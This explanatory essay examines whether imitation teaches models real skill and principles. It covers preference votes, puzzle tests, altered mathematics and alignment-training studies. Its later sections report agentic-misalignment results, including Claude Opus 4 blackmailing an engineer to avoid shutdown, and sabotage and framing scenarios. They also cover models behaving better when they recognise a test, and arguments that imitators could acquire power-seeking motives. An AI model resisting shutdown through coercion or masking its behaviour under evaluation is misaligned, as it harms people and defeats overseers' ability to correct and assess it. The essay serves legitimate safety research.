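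People also tend to choose longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, and visitors compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The ratings agreed closely with WildBench, a chat benchmark scored by a model (rank correlation 0.95), but the assistant with the best score on AIME 2026 came eighth out of ten. This shows that agreement between people and model judges doesn't independently confirm skill, though it doesn't prove that visitors chose badly, since competition mathematics is only a small part of what they ask about.

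### Correcting votes for style

The best-known public ranking is Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which ran the site, published a version corrected for answer length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Arena, as the site is now called, describes the method as adding style to the regression that produces the ratings:

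P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · Δ_f)

The β terms are the two models' ratings, and σ converts the total into a probability. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as length, and γ_f is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The regression estimates all the weights and ratings together, and the corrected ranking uses only the ratings. According to Huang and colleagues, the corrected ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025.

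Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. When they corrected only for formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. Between two equally rated models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, which equals a 30-point lead on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. Many models have similar ratings, so even this small effect can change their ranking. Correcting for all thirteen features of formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

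The corrected rankings did not match independent measures of ability any better than the uncorrected ranking did. Among 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the uncorrected ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks tested, though each difference could be due to chance. The corrections probably didn't help because style and skill were partly linked. Models that used more formatting also tended to have higher ratings, and a longer answer may be more complete. To measure how much of the advantage from style is bias, researchers would need more than votes. They would have to change the presentation of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

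The experiment with the ten agents shows the same ambiguity. Before correction, NVIDIA's own assistant, built on the same base model, was rated 1,182 and the best agent-trained model 1,161. After correction, the two were level. The agents then received the votes on their models and had three more days to train them. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind, after correction, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Either the correction discounted length too little, or the 61-token answers had left out things that people needed. Across the ten models, changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores.

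A correction also misses any feature that nobody measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes adding emoji and positive tone to the correction, after which Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. In an April 2025 statement that Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference.

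The problem gets worse when developers train against a corrected score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with RL, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. RL without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty seems to have led the model to replace one rewarded feature, length, with another, confidence.

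Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. This is because the retrained model writes different answers, so a tester has to examine those and track several features as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed had enough evidence to show that it worked.

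### Letter puzzles with unfamiliar steps

A problem with one right answer can be graded without a judge, but a student may still solve it by repeating a familiar procedure. Researchers therefore change problems so that the familiar procedure doesn't cover them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using DataAlchemy, an artificial setting with strings of letters and two main operations. *Substitution* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and *rotation* moves the first letter to the end. Each problem lists the operations to apply, and the model writes out the string after each one. Substitution followed by rotation turns ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN. The researchers trained the models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

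| Difference between training and test | Fully correct responses |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Familiar operations in a new combination | 0.01% |
| One operation new | 0% |
| All operations new | 0% |
| Strings of three or five letters instead of four | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models copy patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, and their detailed results support this. A model trained only on substitution followed by rotation, then tested on the reverse order, always wrote the wrong intermediate string but the right final answer. It was still substituting first, and the answer was right because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. When the researchers used a third operation for which order does matter, both the steps and the answers were wrong. On strings of an unfamiliar length, models added or dropped letters to match the length in their training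 data.

However, little in the training data would have taught the models to do anything else. In the test of new combinations, one model was trained on every pair except rotation followed by rotation. On that pair, it got the first step right every time and almost always got the second wrong. In training, a first rotation was always followed by a substitution, so "after rotating, substitute" fitted every example. When the researchers made the missing combination 0.015% of the data for further training, the model learned it quickly. That would be surprising if it had lacked the operation itself, but less so if it only needed to learn that the second name mattered.

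More varied training gives better results. For example, Puduppully and colleagues' small arithmetic models still solved most problems somewhat longer than any in their training data.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it says

test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ

where B is the largest possible loss on one problem and Δ, between 0 and 1, is the total variation distance between the training and test problems. This is a ceiling on the error, so it can't show that a model must fail when Δ is large. In the tests of new combinations it says nothing at all. No test problem appeared in training, so Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least 2B, twice the largest error possible.

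The tests of format added noise to the question by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. With 5% noise, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and to 10% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. But even a perfect solver can't recover the original problem if the noise deletes a letter of the string or the name of an operation. Changes to the other words in the question, which are closer to what "format" usually means, did less harm.

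In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that we can learn little about large models from such toy ones. A model with about 600,000 parameters may be too small to reason. The puzzles require only computation, since the model never has to choose an approach or backtrack. The study also has no human comparison, even though people reason badly outside their own field too.

The objection about size is the weakest of these. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and the two larger pretrained models solved 8.5% and 0.01% of new combinations after fine-tuning on the puzzles. The human comparison may also be a weak defense of the models, because most people who had learned to rotate a string could presumably do it twice. But those people would be relying on years of experience following instructions, which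 a model trained only on letter puzzles lacks.

The objection about computation is more serious. DataAlchemy names the procedure a model should follow, so it doesn't test the search for a method, which is what students are supposed to learn from long reasoning traces. The pretrained models' failures also resemble those that Chu and colleagues found after prolonged SFT on a single rule. These failures show that narrow imitation can produce a rigid template, but not how often broad distillation does so.

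### Changed mathematics problems

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies the same idea to competition mathematics. It has a simple version, in which the original method still solves each altered problem, and a hard version, in which it no longer does. All the models tested did significantly worse on the hard version, and most did slightly worse on the simple one. For most models, the simple changes had little effect on scores for problems from the original benchmark's test set. The losses on the simple version therefore seem to come mainly from problems in the benchmark's public training set, which suggests that the models had partly memorised those problems.

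The drop on the hard version is more difficult to interpret because the new problems are also harder. A model that understood the original method perfectly might still not find the new one. A fairer test would compare the altered problems with unrelated problems of equal difficulty. Any extra loss on the altered ones would then have to come from applying the old solution.

The benchmark's published results date from February 2025 and don't describe current models. The gaps were already much smaller than in a 2024 test, where models no stronger than GPT-4 showed relative drops of 58% to 80% on altered problems.

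### Proofs that nobody had written

A model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many other results relied on the assumption that neither exponent could be lowered. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first saves about 1% of the steps before counting overheads, so its importance is theoretical.

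An internal research model at Anthropic found the central algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it found a way to attack the problem those constructions relied on. The session produced 16 million tokens without human input. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to computing a small selection of entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The algorithm takes a known method for computing the whole product and skips the operations that feed only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. They simplified and strengthened the model's result, and a model then verified the main theorems in Lean, a system that checks every step of a formal proof.

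A model can't pass this test by copying form alone, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, however well it reads. The model also can't have recalled the proof, because none existed. It built on known methods, as mathematicians do, but had to work out which one it could adapt and how.

The result is much less informative about imitation, because the paper doesn't describe the model's training. Leading reasoning models go through RL as well as learning from text, so the skill could have come from either or both. One success also doesn't show how often such a model fails on similar problems. To measure what imitation contributes, researchers would have to give equally new problems to a student that had learned only from a teacher's text.

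| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by people or model judges | An answer that looks bad to the judge | Whether its claims are true |
| Votes corrected for style | A lead due only to the measured features | Unmeasured features, and skill that the correction removed |
| Right answers to familiar problems | Form with no working ability behind it | Memorised answers and procedures |
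| Step-by-step checks, as for A* traces | Steps that only sound like the procedure | Whether the model uses the steps to reach its answer |
| New combinations, lengths or formats | A rigid template | Whether the model can find a method by itself |
| Altered mathematics problems | Recall of the original solution | Whether the method now needed was also familiar |
| New proofs checked by machine | Both empty form and recall of a known proof | How reliable the skill is, and which training produced it |

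## Do examples of good conduct teach the principles behind it?

Developers also use imitation to teach models how to behave. They write examples of an assistant that is honest, refuses to help with crimes and accepts correction, then fine-tune a model on these examples. No set of examples covers every situation, so developers have to hope that the model learns the principles behind the examples. A model that has learned only what good answers look like may behave well on familiar requests and badly on others.

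Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a simple case in which examples failed to teach the intended behaviour. The researchers wanted a Gemini model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and generated examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The examples covered only unclear requests, so they were as consistent with always asking as with asking only when a request was unclear.

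### Imitating the reasons too

Christiano, who used a block-stacking robot to illustrate one limit of imitation, also proposed a way to make imitation less superficial. The demonstrator justifies each action, and the learner imitates both the action and the justification. His example comes from the board game Go. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the group escapes if a friendly stone (a ladder breaker) already lies in its path. Good players foresee the result, so they rarely play a ladder out. A learner could study many games without seeing one played out, and would have trouble working out why a distant stone mattered. The player can explain this by writing that the stone breaks a ladder.

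Justifications could also make errors easier to correct. If a Go program plays badly because it misclassifies a living group of stones as dead, its justification may reveal the mistake. Christiano also suggests training the learner against an evaluator whose task is to distinguish its output from a person's. The evaluator can catch a strange action more easily when the learner must also produce a justification that a person might have given. His main doubt is whether imitation is feasible, since acting exactly as a person would may be harder than solving the problem.

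But a justification is also text that a learner can copy. A Go program could learn to write about ladder breakers alongside certain moves without being able to read a ladder. Only its play in new positions would show whether the reasons helped.

### Refusals with and without deliberation

Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind after its Claude 4 models did badly on a test for *agentic misalignment*, meaning harmful actions by a model working on its own. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email. It learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

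In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tool use. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

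The researchers generated tens of thousands of *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. They then sampled new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. (Anthropic's shorter account describes this as rewriting the responses.) Both sets contained only good behaviour, but the second contained more deliberation about ethics. These are the average rates of misbehaviour over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

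| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good responses to honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| Good responses with more deliberation | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | About 1% |

The last set is the most interesting because it contains no honeypots. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to bypass a safeguard to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice but never has to act itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval more often. The assistant declines to name a threshold and discusses what the company should learn from an earlier blackout. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test.

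Training on difficult advice also seems to have generalised further. The model trained this way had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on honeypots had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost stopped blackmailing but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The honeypot training had evidently fixed the tested behaviour more than its cause.

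Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. A more mundane explanation is that the deliberation gave the decision more weight in the loss. Responses in the first set averaged about 3,000 tokens, and the refusal itself may have taken up only a few dozen. A long discussion of why blackmail is wrong increases the number of tokens that bear on the choice.

One of their experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. To make the difficult-advice set, Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Training on the drafts without this rewriting left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than with no training. The drafts already gave advice about the same dilemmas,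 so talking about ethics at length was not enough. It is less clear whether the rewriting helped by improving the reasons or by making the answers more consistent with one another.

The researchers had similar success with text that showed no conversations. They trained base models on synthetic articles about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, some of which narrated the character's thoughts as it made a decision. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefit of such documents lasted through RL. But some of what the models learned was apparently knowledge about a character, because they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

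### One set of examples and two principles

The same examples often fit several principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to control which one a model learns by explaining the intended principle first. After pretraining, they train the model on varied synthetic documents about its *model spec*, the developer's description of how the model should behave. They then fine-tune it on examples.

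Li and colleagues used chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation, trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the other gave more pro-American political opinions. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

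That doesn't yet show that the documents changed what the model learned *from the examples*, since they might have taught the value directly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested for this in six models. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the documents and examples reinforce each other when

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

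Seven of the twelve results were positive, one of them only marginally. For the Llama model, the result was 0.16 for the pro-American value but −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, for affordability. The paper describes the effects as small and inconsistent. The cheese experiment is therefore stronger evidence that documents can steer a model's values than that they change how the model interprets examples.

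Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment. Their spec explained why fear of termination distorts judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were single-turn chats, some with the assistant's reasoning included:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
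| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures. For Qwen3-32B, however, they found that the documents lowered misbehaviour only from 14% to 11%. Li and colleagues themselves found that this model did about as well without the documents when it was trained on up to 80,000 examples with reasoning. The documents may mostly reduce the number of examples needed. The test was also closer to the training material than its format suggests, because the spec dealt directly with self-preservation, the motive that the scenarios try to provoke.

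Li and colleagues compared a spec with five bare rules, one that added the reasons for them, and one of the same length that added detailed subrules instead. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. Merely memorising the explanations as text would have helped the model little here, so this is some of the better evidence that their content matters.

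### Principles that models state but don't follow

A model can also learn to state a principle without acting on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models trained on documents about desirable traits could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Fine-tuning on chats that displayed the traits improved behaviour in all four safety tests, and the documents helped in most of them.

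Baines and colleagues studied this question in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk's charter requires it to favour qualified crews that have had less work, and does not mention price. A rival principle is to pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

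They then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in chat it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. When they repeated the misalignment experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, it was less fragile, but a 2% share of opposing examples still raised its misbehaviour rate from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate reached 65%.

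The first model's change in behaviour does not show that its principles were superficial, because a learner that had understood the charter perfectly might have changed too. Saving money fits all 8,192 examples, and the charter fits all but 164 of them. Suppose that after reading about the charter, a learner gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that clerks should follow it, and that each conflicting example is nine times as likely if clerks should save money than if they should follow the charter. Four such examples are enough to reverse the odds, since 9⁴ is 6,561. The learner would be right about what its examples demonstrate. This is still a problem for developers, because real training data contain mistakes, and a few of them could undo the intended principle.

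The unchanged chat answers are harder to explain, because a learner that had revised its view of a clerk's job should also have changed what it said about the job. After RL on assignments where both principles agreed, a Gemma model often used the charter to narrow down the crews and then picked the cheapest crew anyway, all in a single response. It sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

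Rules without examples did not transfer well either. In another experiment, the examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven deciding clauses. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the gain came from those examples rather than from the principles themselves.

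OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result that supports the same conclusion. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents that show AIs choosing well in fictional dilemmas and give their reasons for rejecting the alternative. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs choosing badly. After RL on mathematics and coding, the two copies still differed on questions close to the documents. They didn't differ overall in realistic tests of agents, and in chat both usually behaved at least as well as a model trained on neither set. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with RL aimed at harmlessness, which may explain why their gains lasted. Methods other than imitation can also teach good conduct broadly. *Reinforcement learning towards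 broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on realistic scenarios improved behaviour well outside the training domains.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a honeypot because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

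Anthropic has some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots when researchers altered its activations to suppress remarks about being tested. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on honeypots, which could have taught it what a honeypot looks like. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that suppressing awareness did not raise self-preservation scores in either of two models. Inducing awareness in one of them did lower its score, from 56.7% to 39.9%, so a model that thinks it is being tested can still look safer than it is.

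As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data. The models could still recognise a contrived situation, however. The difficult-advice result is less open to this objection than the honeypot results, because its training data contain nothing that looks like the test.

A model can also score low on a test of misbehavior because it has lost an ability that misbehaving requires. Google DeepMind's researchers found that training on chats without tools sometimes made their model worse at using tools. In a test where misbehaving requires a tool, such a model may appear to refuse on principle.

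### Telling copied reasons from working ones

Researchers could test whether the reasons given for good actions help improve a model's behaviour with a swap like the one in the maze experiments, where each maze came with another maze's trace. They would keep each good action in a training set but replace its justification with an equally long and thoughtful one from another case. If misbehaviour fell as much as it did with the original justifications, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement.

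Another approach is to change a fact that the reason depends on. In an example response published by Kutasov and colleagues, the trained model accepts its own shutdown because the company's leadership has approved it. Suppose the order came instead from an intruder using a stolen account. A model that had learned why legitimate oversight matters should alert someone, while a model that had learned only to accept shutdown would comply in both versions. The test should also change facts that don't affect the reason, such as the company's line of business, to check that the model's action stays the same.

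Researchers also need to measure judgment and action separately. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines a *judgment-action gap* by having the model first judge a situation as an outside observer, then choose an action in the same situation as the agent. A large gap means that the model applies the principle when judging but not when acting. Baines and colleagues made their test more demanding by making the charter's crew more expensive. The model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew, but the one trained with 2% conflicting examples chose it less often as the price rose.

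### Would a good imitator be safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a model would be as safe as a trustworthy person if it imitated that person *exactly*, including the person's reasons. He contrasts this with training on a measure of success. A test can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that the program does nothing else that is harmful. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would write programs with no hidden functions, because the programmer would.

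Yudkowsky questions how much of this holds when the imitation is inexact. He would trust a copy that was the same person with slightly less intelligence. But a copy that only convinced human judges could differ from the person in any way the judges can't detect, and some of those differences might be dangerous. He also thinks it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. People are far more capable than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that imitated a person exactly would therefore need abilities beyond a person's, and developers would have to trust that machine before they had the safe copy.

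Christiano, whose plan for building safe AI Yudkowsky was criticising, agrees that nobody can rely on perfect imitation. He hopes that imperfect copies will make plenty of ordinary mistakes without working towards harmful ends, and that more capable overseers can check whether any copies are working towards such ends. So they disagree about which kinds of error imitation produces, and a low average loss doesn't show which kinds remain.

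Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell from a person. Training pushes a learner towards being indistinguishable from people, so they argue that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain in detail how the training fails.

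Krueger suggested in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that because human decisions come partly from planning, a flexible learner that imitates them well should recover something like a planning process. It probably won't recover the process exactly. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, and the learner might infer the same process without the limit. The learner could then have reasons to acquire power even though the person had no such reasons. Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters and noted that small errors in imitation might be harmless.

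Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to account for all of its data. People constantly do things that an unlimited planner would not, so a model that plans like a person predicts them better, and training will favour it. They also consider a planner inside the imitator that copies people during training in order to pursue its own goals later. Such a planner would only approve predictions that another part of the network had already worked out. They expect training to gradually remove it or repurpose it, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

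The reply to Krueger is strong against a learner that plans without limit everywhere, since its predictions would often be wrong. It is weaker if the person's limited planning horizon rarely affected the recorded decisions. A planner with that horizon and one without any limit would then fit the data almost equally well, just as two rules for braking can fit every recording of the same driver, and they would differ only in situations the person never faced.

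Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also covers only extinction, not lesser harms such as blackmail, which people do commit. A model that faithfully imitates human writing can reproduce blackmail. It can also reproduce the behaviour of AIs in human fiction, which is where Kutasov and colleagues suspect Claude learned to blackmail. The argument also doesn't apply to models that are later trained with RL, because RL trains them to earn reward rather than to resemble a person.

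The two depths of imitation call for different safeguards. A model that has copied only the surface of good conduct is likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, and varied tests may well expose it. A model that has copied the process behind the conduct should handle those situations better, but it may also acquire flaws and motives that its trainers never meant to pass on, as happens with preferences in subliminal learning. If Krueger's planner existed, it would probably pass most tests for surface imitation, because it would have learned more than the surface. Detecting it would require testing it on decisions whose important consequences lie beyond the planning horizon of the person it learned from.
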